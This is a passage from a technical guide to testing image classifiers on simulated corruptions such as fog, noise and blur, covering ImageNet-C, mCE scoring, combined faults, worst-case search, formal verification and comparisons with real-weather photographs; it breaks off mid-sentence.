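Three of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are types of noise, so noise makes up a fifth of the average score. Yin and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on 12 of the 15 corruptions and found that training with noise raised average accuracy from 50.9 to 57.4 per cent, a gain of 6.5 points. Accuracy rose by about 25 points on each of the three noise types, but by an average of only 0.3 points on the other nine corruptions. Counting noise once, as the average of its three types, cuts the overall gain to 2.8 points and widens AutoAugment's lead over noise training from 1.4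 points to 3.7.

To find near-duplicates, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, train three copies of a network. The standard copy s sees only clean pictures, copy m₁ also trains on corruption 1, and copy m₂ also trains on corruption 2. R(m, c) is a copy's accuracy under corruption c divided by its clean accuracy. The overlapping score is

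O = max{ 0, ½ · [ (R(m₁, c₂) − R(s, c₂)) / (R(m₂, c₂) − R(s, c₂)) + (R(m₂, c₁) − R(s, c₁)) / (R(m₁, c₁) − R(s, c₁)) ] }.

Training on corruption 2 improves a network's accuracy on corruption 2, and the first fraction is the share of that improvement the network gets by training on corruption 1 instead. The other fraction is the same with the corruptions swapped. For example, suppose the standard copy keeps 50 per cent of its clean accuracy under either corruption, and that training on the same corruption raises this to 90 per cent while training on the other one raises it to 80. Both fractions are then 0.3/0.4, so the score is 0.75.

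In ImageNet-C, the three noise types overlapped heavily, and noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression also overlapped significantly. Laugros and colleagues put the three noises, four blurs and pixelation in one group and the other seven corruptions in another. ANT lowered the average corruption error by 21 points in the first group and by only 5 in the second, compared with an ordinary ResNet-50.

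The score can also show which kinds of corruption a set is missing. Laugros and colleagues found two corruptions that did not overlap with any in ImageNet-C. One paints over the edges of the picture, and the other covers a random square, as a leaf on the lens might. Networks trained with ANT and DeepAugment had corruption errors of 71 and 72 on the covered-square corruption, worse than the ordinary network's 63, even though both do much better than it on ImageNet-C.

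Laugros and colleagues suggest, as a possible rule, adding a corruption to a set only if it overlaps with none already there. Their next paper, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021), gives a reason not to apply this rule too strictly. They sorted 40 corruptions into six groups by their overlaps, then tested 21 networks. The average correlation between corruptions was 0.67 within groups and 0.10 between groups.

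They also built thousands of random sets and checked how closely scores on each set correlated with accuracy on five collections of unusual images, such as drawings and objects in odd positions. Sets with one corruption from every group had an average correlation of 0.72, and sets with three from every group had 0.75, so near-duplicates still add some information. Letting some groups outnumber others lowered the correlation. Averaging within each group first, then across groups, keeps the information from near-duplicates without giving noise corruptions extra weight.

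The overlapping score takes a lot of computation because it requires training a network on each corruption. For ImageNet-C, this took two weeks on one graphics processor, using a tenth of ImageNet's classes. Hasan and Peng instead looked for redundancy in the results of CrowdCC, their crowd-counting test. For each of the 23 corruptions, they listed how much it increased the error of 26 models on four datasets, then calculated the rank correlation between every pair of lists.

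Only one of the 253 pairs of corruptions had a correlation above 0.90, and seven more were between 0.80 and 0.90. The highest correlation, 0.944, was between lens flare and depth-aware haze, even though flare arises in the lens and haze in the air. Vignetting, which darkens a picture's corners, had a correlation of 0.890 with cast shadows. Grouping corruptions by physical cause therefore doesn't reliably group them by effect, although the median correlation was somewhat higher within families (0.659) than between them (0.506).

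Some of this correlation is probably an artifact of measuring error increases relative to each model's clean error. Clean error is very small on one of the four datasets, so almost any corruption looks severe there, which pushes all the correlations up. A tester can check for this by calculating the correlations separately for each dataset.

Hasan and Peng kept the correlated corruptions because a tester who finds a weakness needs to know its cause. A lens hood may fix flare but does nothing about haze. This is a good reason to report both results, but a single score for ranking models should still count a correlated pair only once.

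### Familiar and unfamiliar corruptions

The training data can also make a set of corruptions easier than it looks. As the first section explained, Li and colleagues found pictures like those in ImageNet-C in a large web collection, and they built LAION-C from distortions that web pictures hardly ever contain:

- **Mosaic** replaces each small tile with another picture of similar colour.
- **Glitched** shifts horizontal strips and colour channels out of place.
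- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as bent line segments.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with overlapping figures such as circles and stars.
- **Stickers** pastes on patches of other images.
- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares.

Li and colleagues checked that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C by calculating the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the network features of two picture collections and is zero when their statistics match. The distance from the web collection was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. But severe damage also changes these features, so a large distance doesn't prove that a distortion is rare. A more direct test would be to train the same network twice, once on the full web collection and once with the foggy, noisy and blurred pictures removed.

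Li and colleagues tested 58 classifiers on ImageNet-C and LAION-C, using 16 broad categories. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed close to or above 60 per cent at every severity level. On LAION-C it was much lower and fell more steeply. LAION-C also separated the models better. Among nine models trained on web pictures, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10 on other benchmarks of unusual images.

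They also showed the distorted pictures to 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each one and gave 11,400 answers in all. The best classifier and the best person were about equally accurate on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, but the classifier was far more accurate on the other three distortions. So although web-trained classifiers may owe part of their ImageNet-C scores to having seen similar damage, the best of them also cope well with damage they have almost certainly never seen.

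A test of how a camera will perform in use can include corruptions that also appear in the classifier's training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose their corruptions for being common in natural images. A harbour camera will record fog many times a year but never a mosaic of other photographs. If its classifier handles fog because it was trained on a million foggy web pictures, the operator still has a working camera.

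Training on web images hasn't made every familiar corruption harmless. *SwordBench* (2026) applied ImageNet-C's 19 corruptions to CLIP, which learned from captioned web images. Only shot noise and Gaussian noise caused consistent accuracy drops across different versions of the network. Noise is common on the web, so exposure to it during training evidently wasn't enough on its own to make CLIP robust to it.

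CrowdCC supports the same conclusion. Under sensor and exposure faults, the error of its one CLIP-based counting model rose by 78 per cent, compared with an average of 63 per cent for all 26 models. However, this model had been further trained on crowd pictures, which may have weakened any robustness it got from CLIP.

### Combined corruptions

Most corruption tests apply one fault at a time, although, as *AegisBench* acknowledges, a real flood at night combines several. Hasan and Peng also leave combinations such as low light, motion blur and compression untested. Combinations are hard to test because there are so many of them. ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions form 105 pairs, and with five severity levels for each corruption, testing every pair takes 2,625 test sets, compared with 75 for single corruptions.

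Some benchmarks test a few combinations. *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation* (2021) pairs black-and-white pixel noise with rotation, and *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) includes rain at night and snow at night. The tester can limit the number of combinations by identifying which faults share a cause. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* does this by varying causes such as lighting, exposure, aperture and ISO, which then determine the blur, noise and contrast. It finds that the effect of any one factor depends heavily on how the factors are linked in a given setting.

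A low-light test that combines severe motion blur with severe shot noise, or leaves both out, may not match any image a camera would produce. When the light falls to a quarter of its earlier level at dusk, a camera can make the exposure four times as long. It then collects as many photons as before, but any motion blur is four times as long. If it raises the gain instead, the blur stays the same but the sensor collects a quarter of the photons, so shot noise doubles relative to the signal.

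*E-VLA* (2026) shows how quickly a longer exposure can become a problem. A robot arm picked up and placed objects using an ordinary camera while the light was dimmed and the exposure lengthened together. It succeeded every time at 100 milliseconds, 40 per cent of the time at 300, and never at 1,000. A classifier's accuracy might fall more slowly, since it doesn't have to guide a moving arm.

*SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a test of software that tracks a moving camera's position, calculates motion blur from two measurable quantities, the camera's speed and its exposure time. At s km/h and an exposure of e milliseconds, the camera moves (s/3.6)·(e/1000) metres while the shutter is open, or 28 cm at 50 km/h and 20 milliseconds. The test also combines rain with motion blur and with dirt on the lens. The combination of rain and dirt has four levels, from 3 mm/h of rain with 15 specks of dirt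 to 200 mm/h with 150 specks.

Increasing the severity of both faults together shows how accuracy changes as conditions get worse, but not whether the faults make each other worse. To find that out, the tester needs results for clean pictures, each fault alone, and both together, all at the same settings. Suppose accuracy is 85 per cent on clean pictures, 77 in rain, 75 in low light and 52 in both. The separate losses add up to 18 points, but the combined loss is 33, so single-fault tests would miss the 15 points that come from the interaction, nearly half of the total loss.

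The order in which corruptions are applied changes the result. Suppose a tester adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.18 and then applies a blur that averages 25 neighbouring pixels. The blur cuts the noise to 0.18/√25, or 0.036. Blurring first leaves the noise at 0.18. This order matches a camera, where the lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise.

Corti, Becker and Saukh (2026), in *No Frames, Just Frequencies*, apply ImageNet-C's functions in the order weather, blur, noise and digital effects, with at most one function from each stage per picture. Even ten functions at two levels give 3 × 5 × 9 × 7 = 945 combinations, including the clean picture. They tested three small classifiers on 63 of these, and one averaged only 38 per cent accuracy. When trained on each combination before being tested on it, that classifier averaged 61 per cent, so the pictures still held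 much usable information. The weather stage contains only brightness, so these results don't cover fog or rain.

Their order suits fog but needs changing for rain. A streak already shows a drop's movement during the exposure, so blurring the picture afterwards smears it twice. Drops on the lens move with the camera, so its movement doesn't blur them at all. For rain at dusk seen from a moving car, a better order is:

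1. Darken the scene and, if possible, add wet surfaces.
2. Add the veil from distant drops, using the distance to each object.
3. Blur the scene to match the car's movement during the exposure.
4. Add streaks whose length fits the same exposure and speed.
5. Add out-of-focus drops on the lens or windscreen.
6. Add shot noise and read noise for the remaining light and the chosen gain.
7. Apply the camera's processing and compression.

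Steps 1 to 6 should use values proportional to light. The tester should choose the exposure and gain once and use them throughout, so that the blur, streaks and noise are consistent with a single photograph. Testing should start at mild levels, because two moderate corruptions together can hide an object that would stay visible under either one alone.

### A procedure for choosing the set

1. **Write down the purpose and the operating conditions.** *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) asks auditors to define the intended use and conditions first, and to limit their conclusions to what they tested. A forecast of performance should take its list from weather records and the camera's own faulty pictures, a stress test from every stage between the scene and the saved file, and a test of unfamiliar input from distortions that the training pictures lack.

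2. **Add the combinations that occur together.** A northern harbour might need snow with low light, and fog with the noise that a higher gain brings. Each one needs its single-fault versions for comparison.

3. **Group the near-duplicates.** Running ten or twenty varied classifiers on all the candidates and correlating the results is much cheaper than calculating overlapping scores. If two corruptions have a correlation of about 0.9, the tester can drop one or average the two.

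4. **Hold some corruptions back.** Mintun and colleagues compare a set of corruptions to a very small dataset, which needs a separate part for the final test. The two parts have to be dissimilar. When Yin and colleagues trained networks on all of CIFAR-10-C's corruptions except the one they were testing, accuracy on shot noise rose from 68 to 93 per cent, because other kinds of noise remained in the training set. Accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0 to 90.6. Holding back shot noise alone therefore tests very little, and the tester should hold back all the noise or all the fog-like corruptions. ImageNet-C's four development corruptions are also so similar to the main 15 that tuning a classifier on them partly tunes it to the test.

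5. **Disclose what the classifier trained on.** The report should name every augmentation, including those that only resemble a test corruption, such as overlaid shifted copies in a test with motion blur. For a web-trained classifier, it should name the image collection, or state that the developer hasn't disclosed it.

6. **Recalculate the ranking with each group left out.** If the leading classifier changes when one group goes, as it nearly did for Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment, the tester should publish both rankings and say which group decides between them.

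## Running the test and scoring the classifier

Running ImageNet-C gives 76 error rates for each classifier, one on clean images and 75 on corrupted ones. Most papers condense them into a mean corruption error (mCE). The classifiers' ranking can depend on the choice of summary and on details of how the tester prepares the images.

### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

Hendrycks and Dietterich define the corruption error of a classifier f on a corruption c as

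CE(f, c) = Σ E(f, s, c) / Σ E(AlexNet, s, c),

where E(f, s, c) is the percentage of images that f gets wrong at level s, and each sum runs over the five levels. The mCE is the mean of the 15 corruption errors. It is usually written as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better.

The relative corruption error counts only the mistakes that the corruption adds:

relative CE(f, c) = Σ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] / Σ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)].

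The relative mCE is the mean of the relative corruption error over the 15 corruptions. The original paper prints the formula for this error without the square brackets, but only subtracting the clean error at all five severity levels reproduces the paper's results.

Suppose a classifier gets 23.9 per cent of clean images wrong, and 42, 48, 54, 58 and 68 per cent wrong at the five levels of fog. The fog errors add up to 270. AlexNet's fog errors average 81.9 per cent and add up to 409.5, so the classifier's corruption error is 270/409.5, or 66 per cent. The relative version subtracts each model's clean error at every level before dividing. This leaves 270 − 5 × 23.9 = 150.5 for the classifier and 409.5 − 5 × 43.5 = 192 for AlexNet, which gives 78 per cent. The five fog error rates are invented, but their total roughly matches that of ResNet-50, whose published fog scores are 66 and 79.

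Here are the historical scores of three networks:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |

Anyone choosing by clean accuracy would have picked ResNet-50 over DenseNet-121, although DenseNet-121 does better on both corruption scores.

ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on all 15 corruptions, but its relative mCE is worse because it has a much lower clean error and therefore more accuracy to lose. Relative mCE alone can make a bad classifier look good. A classifier that guesses at random among ImageNet's 1,000 classes is just as accurate on corrupted images as on clean ones, so its relative mCE is 0, even though its mCE is 129.

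### What dividing by AlexNet's error does

Dividing by AlexNet's errors sets each corruption's weight in the average. The table shows how much a classifier's score rises when its error rate on one corruption, averaged over the five levels, increases by one percentage point.

| Corruption | AlexNet's mean error | Rise in mCE | Rise in relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 56.5% | 0.118 | 0.51 |
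| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 0.110 | 0.39 |
| Fog | 81.9% | 0.081 | 0.17 |
| Snow | 86.7% | 0.077 | 0.15 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 0.072 | 0.14 |

A mistake on a brightened picture therefore adds 1.6 times as much to mCE as a mistake on a picture with impulse noise, only because AlexNet made fewer errors under brightness. Suppose classifier A's error rate is 5 percentage points lower than B's under brightness and 7 points higher under impulse noise, and the two tie on everything else. B has the lower average error, but A has the lower mCE, because the brightness result lowers A's mCE relative to B's by 5 × 0.118 = 0.59 points and the impulse noise result raises it by only 7 × 0.072 = 0.50.

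Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any classifier can serve as the baseline, even one that misclassifies every image. That baseline would weight all corruptions equally, and B would rank first.

Relative mCE weights the corruptions even more unevenly, because AlexNet lost only 13 points to brightness and 17 to JPEG compression. ResNet-50's relative errors on JPEG compression and elastic transformation are 132 and 146. Its average over the other 13 corruptions is 99.8, about level with AlexNet.

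If a tester adds a new corruption, such as rain, there is no published AlexNet error to divide the classifier's error by. The tester would have to run AlexNet on the new images or report plain error rates instead.

### Other summaries

Mean accuracy is the share of corrupted test images that the classifier labels correctly. Unlike mean corruption error (mCE), it needs no reference network. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) reports both measures, with a mean accuracy of 39.2 per cent for ResNet-50.

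Tests of object detectors often report the score on corrupted pictures as a percentage of the score on clean ones. *Corruption Benchmarking*, part of the documentation for the MMDetection library of detectors, lists Faster R-CNN with a score of 36.3 on clean pictures and 18.2 on corrupted ones, which is 50.2 per cent. Cascade R-CNN drops from 40.4 to 20.1, which is 49.7 per cent. Cascade R-CNN therefore scores higher on corrupted pictures but looks slightly less robust by this measure.

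Scoring a classifier on its worst corruption keeps a good average from hiding a severe weakness, but which corruption counts as worst can depend on the scale the tester chooses. ResNet-50's highest corruption error is 89, on frosted-glass blur, where it gets about 74 per cent of pictures wrong. Under impulse noise its corruption error is only 83, but it gets about 77 per cent wrong. The worst-corruption score also depends on the severity levels set for a single corruption, so making one corruption much stronger can worsen every classifier's score.

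A curve of accuracy against a physical parameter is more useful to an operator than any of these. Suppose a road camera needs 90 per cent accuracy, and its classifier scores 93 per cent at β = 0.010 and 87 per cent at β = 0.015. A straight line between the two points crosses 90 per cent at β = 0.0125, or a visibility of about 240 m. If accuracy falls below the limit and recovers in thicker fog, the operator should use the first crossing.

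Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, plotted such curves for six small networks that read German speed-limit signs. The most accurate network on clean images, at 98.8 per cent, did worse in very thick haze than a similar network that scored 98.4 per cent on clean images. Among the four simpler networks, the one that was most accurate on clean images was overtaken in even slight haze. They suggest that a system with a haze sensor could switch networks as the haze thickens.

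### Worst-case search

All the scores so far average over pictures at chosen settings. A worst-case score counts a picture as correct only if the classifier gets it right at every setting in a range. *DeepCert* uses three corruptions with a strength ε between 0 and 1:

- Haze returns (1 − ε)x + εC, where C is the colour of the haze. This is the fog equation with the same transmission, 1 − ε, at every pixel.
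- Contrast returns (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε), clipped to between 0 and 1. It makes dark areas darker and bright areas brighter, whereas ImageNet-C's contrast function does the opposite.
- Blur replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve whose width is proportional to ε.

For each picture, the program looks for the strength ε at which the network first fails. It starts at ε = 0.5. If the network classifies the picture correctly, the program tries 0.75 next, and if not, 0.25. It keeps halving the interval until it is narrower than 0.002, which takes nine steps.

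The halving search works only if a picture that fails at one strength also fails at every higher one. This was not true of one CIFAR-10 picture of a truck. The network classified it as a car at ε = 0.0723, 0.10 and 0.15, as a truck again at 0.18 and 0.20, and as a bird at 0.365. The search reported 0.365 and missed the error at 0.0723, where the haze is very thin and removes as much contrast as a fog with 800 m visibility removes from an object 20 m away. Testing every multiple of 0.02 would probably have caught the error.

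Corruptions with a random pattern need a search over seeds as well. If a classifier gets a snowy picture right for 95 per cent of seeds, the chance that it gets the picture right for all of 20 independent seeds is only 36 per cent. A worst-case score for snow therefore depends on how many seeds the search tried, and readers can't interpret it unless the tester states that number.

### Formal verification

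A search can find a failure but can't prove that none exists. For haze, Paterson and colleagues obtained proofs with Marabou, a program that checks mathematical statements about neural networks. Marabou looks for a solution that meets four conditions:

1. ε lies between 0 and a chosen limit p.
2. Every pixel equals (1 − ε)x + εC.
3. The class scores are the ones the network computes from those pixels.
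4. Some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one.

A solution is a hazy version of the picture that the network misclassifies. If there is no solution, the network classifies the picture correctly at every haze strength up to p, including those that a test would skip.

Haze suits this method because each pixel value changes linearly with ε. The networks that Marabou handles here consist of units that output either zero or a weighted sum, so each class score is piecewise linear in ε. The same method could probably handle contrast, because its formula before clipping, 0.5 + (x − 0.5)/(1 − ε), is linear in 1/(1 − ε). Blur is harder because its weights depend on ε through exponentials. Paterson and colleagues verified only haze and tested contrast and blur.

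The proofs covered 30 images for each of two small speed-sign networks and 30 for each of two small CIFAR-10 networks, which classified less than half of clean images correctly. The proofs agreed with the binary search on every speed sign, but on CIFAR-10 they showed that the search was wrong about the truck image. The more accurate convolutional networks had only ordinary tests, not proofs.

Such a proof covers only one picture, one haze colour and one formula, so it doesn't extend to haze that thickens with distance, added noise or another picture from the same camera. Snow would be far harder to verify because ImageNet-C's snow function draws a random number for every pixel, which means more than 50,000 unknowns for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, whereas haze has only one.

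A proof also doesn't guarantee that the object is still visible. At ε = 1 the picture is a single plain colour, and both convolutional speed-sign networks classified it as the same speed limit. Signs with that limit therefore seemed almost immune to haze. A sensible value of p has to be based on human viewers' judgement or on the fog expected on site.

### Preparing the images

The same classifier can get different scores on the same 15 corruptions. Mintun and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory instead of using stored images, and they warn that this can change results, especially for corruptions that alter fine detail. Their ordinary ResNet-50 had an error rate of 58.1 per cent on ImageNet-C, compared with 60.8 per cent for the one Schneider and colleagues tested. The two networks were also trained differently, so storage may explain only part of the gap.

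The order of resizing and corruption matters most for noise. PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a packaged version of the benchmark's code, is meant for images already reduced to 224 pixels. Shrinking an image averages out noise, so level 5 Gaussian noise added to a photograph 896 pixels wide is not much stronger than level 1 once the photograph is reduced to 224. Fog added before shrinking keeps its full strength. Corrupting first would therefore inflate a classifier's score on noise but not on fog.

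The released ImageNet-C pictures are already cropped to 224 pixels. Standard ImageNet code enlarges them to 256 pixels and keeps only the central 224, which discards 23 per cent of each picture. Using a classifier with a larger input, such as 448 pixels, requires enlarging the pictures, which doubles the width of every blur and turns each noisy pixel into a small blotch. Hendrycks and Dietterich offer several editions for different input sizes, but editions can also differ in corruption strength, as the section on severity levels showed for CIFAR-10-C.

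The corruptions can change between software versions. Version 1.0.0 of one popular package replaced the code for snow and motion blur, and version 1.1.0 fixed motion blur on small images, according to the changelog on Safety CLI's *Imagecorruptions* page. Even with the same version, random patterns differ between runs unless the tester fixes the seed, and MMDetection warns that its results may vary slightly for this reason.

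### Classifiers that adapt to the test images

Whether the classifier may learn from the test images has a much larger effect than any of these. Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network with a stored mean and variance. The stored values come from clean training images, and fog or noise makes them wrong. Adaptation recalculates them from the corrupted images, without any labels and without retraining:

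mean used = (N·μ₁ + n·μ₂)/(N + n).

Here μ₁ is the stored mean, μ₂ is the mean over a batch of n test images, and N controls how much weight the stored mean gets. The variance follows the same rule. With N = 16 and a batch of 8, the stored value gets two-thirds of the weight.

Schneider and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet-C. The table gives the mean corruption error (mCE). "Full" means the network used thousands of pictures with the same corruption at the same severity level.

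| Network | No adaptation | Batches of 8 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| With AugMix training | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| With ANT training | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.6 |

Adapting to just one image at a time lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 71.4. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020), written at the same time, also found a significant improvement. Full adaptation improved ResNet-50 more than ANT training did. ANT scores better than AugMix without adaptation but worse with adaptation.

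Schneider and colleagues argue that benchmarks without adaptation underestimate classifiers in many applications, because a camera in a hailstorm takes one picture of hail after another. They recommend publishing scores with and without adaptation. That seems right for a fixed camera, but an ImageNet-C batch is unusually helpful because it contains many different objects under exactly one corruption at one strength. When the researchers shuffled all corruptions and levels together, adaptation reduced ResNet-50's error only from 61.1 to 60.9 per cent. Adaptation also did not improve networks trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, and the largest of them got slightly worse, from 45.7 to 47.3.

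A tester can accidentally switch on adaptation by leaving the network in training mode. Batch normalisation then uses the statistics of each test batch, and the score changes with the batch size.

### Sampling error

If a classifier misclassifies a share p of n independent images, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50 per cent error, this is 0.2 percentage points for 50,000 images and 1.6 points for 1,000. About 95 per cent of repeated samples would give a result within two standard errors of the true error rate, so a result from 1,000 images has a margin of about 3 points either way.

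That margin makes the visibility limit uncertain too. In the road-camera example, 1,000 pictures give a margin of about 1.9 points at 90 per cent accuracy. Accuracy falls by 1.2 points for each 0.001 increase in β, so β at the crossing could be from about 0.011 to 0.014, and the visibility from about 270 m to 215 m. A cautious operator would switch the camera off when visibility drops to 270 m.

Testing two classifiers on the same pictures measures the difference between them more precisely than their separate margins of error would indicate, because only pictures that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pictures, only classifier A is right on 60 and only classifier B is right on 40. A leads by 2 points, with a standard error of about √(60 + 40)/1,000, or 1 point. If both classifiers had error rates of 50 per cent, treating their results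 as independent would give a standard error of about 2.2 points.

ImageNet-C's 3.75 million test images are 75 versions of each of 50,000 photographs, so an average over all of them is less precise than an average over 3.75 million independent images. A photograph that is hard to classify in fog tends to be hard in snow too. If the correlation between versions is 0.4, the standard error of the average is about 0.14 percentage points, more than five times what it would be with independent images. The tester can estimate the standard error by resampling the photographs many times with replacement, keeping all 75 versions of each photograph together, and recalculating the score each time.

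None of this accounts for random variation between training runs. Mintun and colleagues trained most of their networks five times, and the standard deviation of the ImageNet-C error was 0.4 points for ordinary training and 0.7 for AugMix. Showing that one training method beats another therefore requires training several networks with each, however many test pictures there are.

### Two toolkits

The Python package imagecorruptions applies the ImageNet-C functions to a tester's own images, but it has no rain function. The tester supplies an image, the name of a corruption and a severity from 1 to 5. Unlike the original code, the package accepts greyscale images and images of any size and shape. According to the package description, mirrored on CERN's *imagecorruptions* page, it should not be used to make training images. The package was last updated in December 2020, according to DepScope's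 *imagecorruptions* page, so testers should check that it still produces the expected images with current versions of the libraries it uses. imgaug offers the same functions with a setting for the random seed.

AI Verify, a general toolkit for testing AI systems, includes a toolbox for testing image classifiers on corrupted pictures. Two Singapore government bodies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the Personal Data Protection Commission, launched the toolkit in May 2022, and it became open source in June 2023, according to the AI Verify Foundation. The foundation's *Image Corruption Toolbox* describes four groups of corruptions: noise, blur, digital changes, and environmental effects, including rain, fog and snow. For each corruption, the toolbox makes five versions of every test picture, runs the classifier on them and plots accuracy against severity.

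The rain function adds rain to a picture at five strengths. A tester can run it alone, and a notebook shows the effect of different parameter values. But neither the toolbox's documentation nor AI Verify's *Algorithm* page for the environmental corruptions explains how the function draws the rain. Neither gives a rain rate, drop size or exposure for any of the five strengths.

A tester can learn most of what a function that adds streaks does by running it on two artificial pictures. On a plain grey picture, every streak comes from the function, so the tester can measure the streaks' number, length and brightness, then run the function again to see whether they are random. A picture that is half black and half white shows whether the function also adds a veil, because a veil reduces the difference in brightness between the two halves.

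Other details of AI Verify affect the score. It passes image files to the classifier, and its sample code shrinks them to 224 pixels after the corruption, which weakens noise in large photographs. The sample code also takes the network out of training mode, so batch normalisation doesn't adapt by accident. The toolbox's seed setting selects which sample pictures to display and isn't documented as a way to repeat the same rain. piwheels' *aiverify-environment-corruptions* page lists three full releases between April and August 2025, so a published score needs a version number.

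### Reporting checklist

A test report should include:

- The clean error and the raw error for every corruption at every level, so that readers can apply their own weights.
- The formula for any summary score and, for mCE, the source of the AlexNet errors.
- The name and version of the corruption code with all its parameter values, or the name of the released image set.
- The order of resizing, cropping, corruption and compression, and the classifier's input size.
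- The random seeds and, for a worst-case score, the range of settings and the number of tries per picture.
- Whether the classifier adapted to the test images and, if it did, the batch size and whether batches mixed corruptions.
- The number of different photographs, the margin of error and the number of training runs.
- For an accuracy limit, the required accuracy and the parameter value where the curve crosses it, with a margin.
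- For a formal proof, the exact formula and range, how many pictures the tester submitted, and how many proofs succeeded, failed or ran out of time.
- Sample pictures at every level, including some that the classifier got wrong.

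## Checking the test against real weather and real cameras

A score on simulated weather can help predict which of two classifiers will do better in real fog, which is all that someone choosing between them needs. It can also help predict how much accuracy a classifier will lose, if one that loses 20 points in simulated fog also loses about 20 points in real fog. An operator needs this second prediction to decide when to switch off a road camera.

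A synthetic test can rank models correctly even if it misjudges how much their performance drops. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) compares four AI models that detect road debris on real and synthetic images. All four scored lower on the synthetic images, but their ranking was the same. *Failure or Drift?* (2026), a study of software that maps its surroundings from a moving camera, judges synthetic corruptions by whether they preserve the ranking of the methods and the way they fail, without requiring equal errors.

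A realistic appearance does not guarantee that either prediction is correct, even if the simulation matches real photographs in contrast and colour, as Hasan and Peng require of their simulated rain.

### Simulated corruptions against ACDC

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared how segmentation networks trained on the clear street scenes of Cityscapes scored under simulated and real corruptions. For the simulated score, they applied ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to Cityscapes validation images at level 3, since earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. For the real score, they used ACDC, a set of street photographs taken in fog, rain and snow, and at night. Both scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes.

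They then calculated the correlation between the two scores across networks, where 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line. The study lists 26 combinations of network design and size for Cityscapes. The last column gives a rough 95 per cent range for each correlation, calculated as if these combinations were independent networks.

| Simulated | Real | Correlation | Rough range |
|---|---|---|---|
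| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

The true ranges are probably wider, because many of the networks are different sizes of one design. Each network's score on its worst corruption predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its mean score did. Two other accuracy measures also gave positive correlations, between 0.69 and 0.86.

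Simulated fog was a poor predictor of which networks performed well in real fog. Simulated frost appeared to be a better predictor, although their ranges overlap. Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that testers no longer need to photograph such conditions is therefore too strong for fog.

The paper suggests that networks may respond similarly to frost and real fog. Severity could also matter. At level 3, ImageNet-C's fog leaves even nearby objects with only 29 per cent of their contrast. Its frost keeps 70 per cent of the original photograph, which may be closer to what real fog does to nearby cars and people. Repeating the comparison at all five levels would show whether lighter simulated fog better predicts results in real fog.

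The weak result for brightness is less surprising, because ImageNet-C's brightness function lightens pictures, while night darkens them. The study has no simulated rain to compare with real rain, because ImageNet-C doesn't include it.

Even the high correlations don't show that accuracy falls by the same amount in simulated weather as in real weather. If every network lost 10 points of accuracy in simulated snow and 30 in real snow, the correlation between the two sets of accuracies would still be 1.

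The correlations also compare scores, not losses, so part of the agreement may come from some networks being better in all conditions. If scores on clean images had a correlation of 0.8 with both the simulated and the real scores, this alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between the two. Removing the effect of the clean scores would then reduce the 0.759 to about 0.33.

The two sets of photographs also show different places. Cityscapes comes from 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries, whereas ACDC covers towns, motorways and countryside in Switzerland, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets. A network that handles country roads badly will score lower on ACDC in any weather. ACDC's makers used corresponding pictures taken in normal conditions to help them label what the bad weather obscured (*ACDC*, 2021).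 Comparing each network's score on the bad-weather pictures with its score on the normal ones would give a loss that depends much less on location.

These results may not apply to classifiers. A segmentation network labels every pixel, including distant buildings that fog hides first, whereas a classifier usually names one object near the camera. Tests with simulated snow could therefore rank segmentation networks correctly but classifiers incorrectly, or the other way round.

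### The dispute over classifiers

Two groups reached opposite conclusions in 2020 about whether a classifier's robustness to synthetic corruptions carries over to unaltered photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions and found that little of it does.

They first removed the effect of general quality. A classifier that does well on the standard test usually does well on other photographs too, so they fitted a curve β to 78 classifiers with ordinary training. The curve predicts accuracy on a new set, acc₂, from accuracy on the standard test, acc₁. Effective robustness is whatever a classifier f achieves beyond that prediction:

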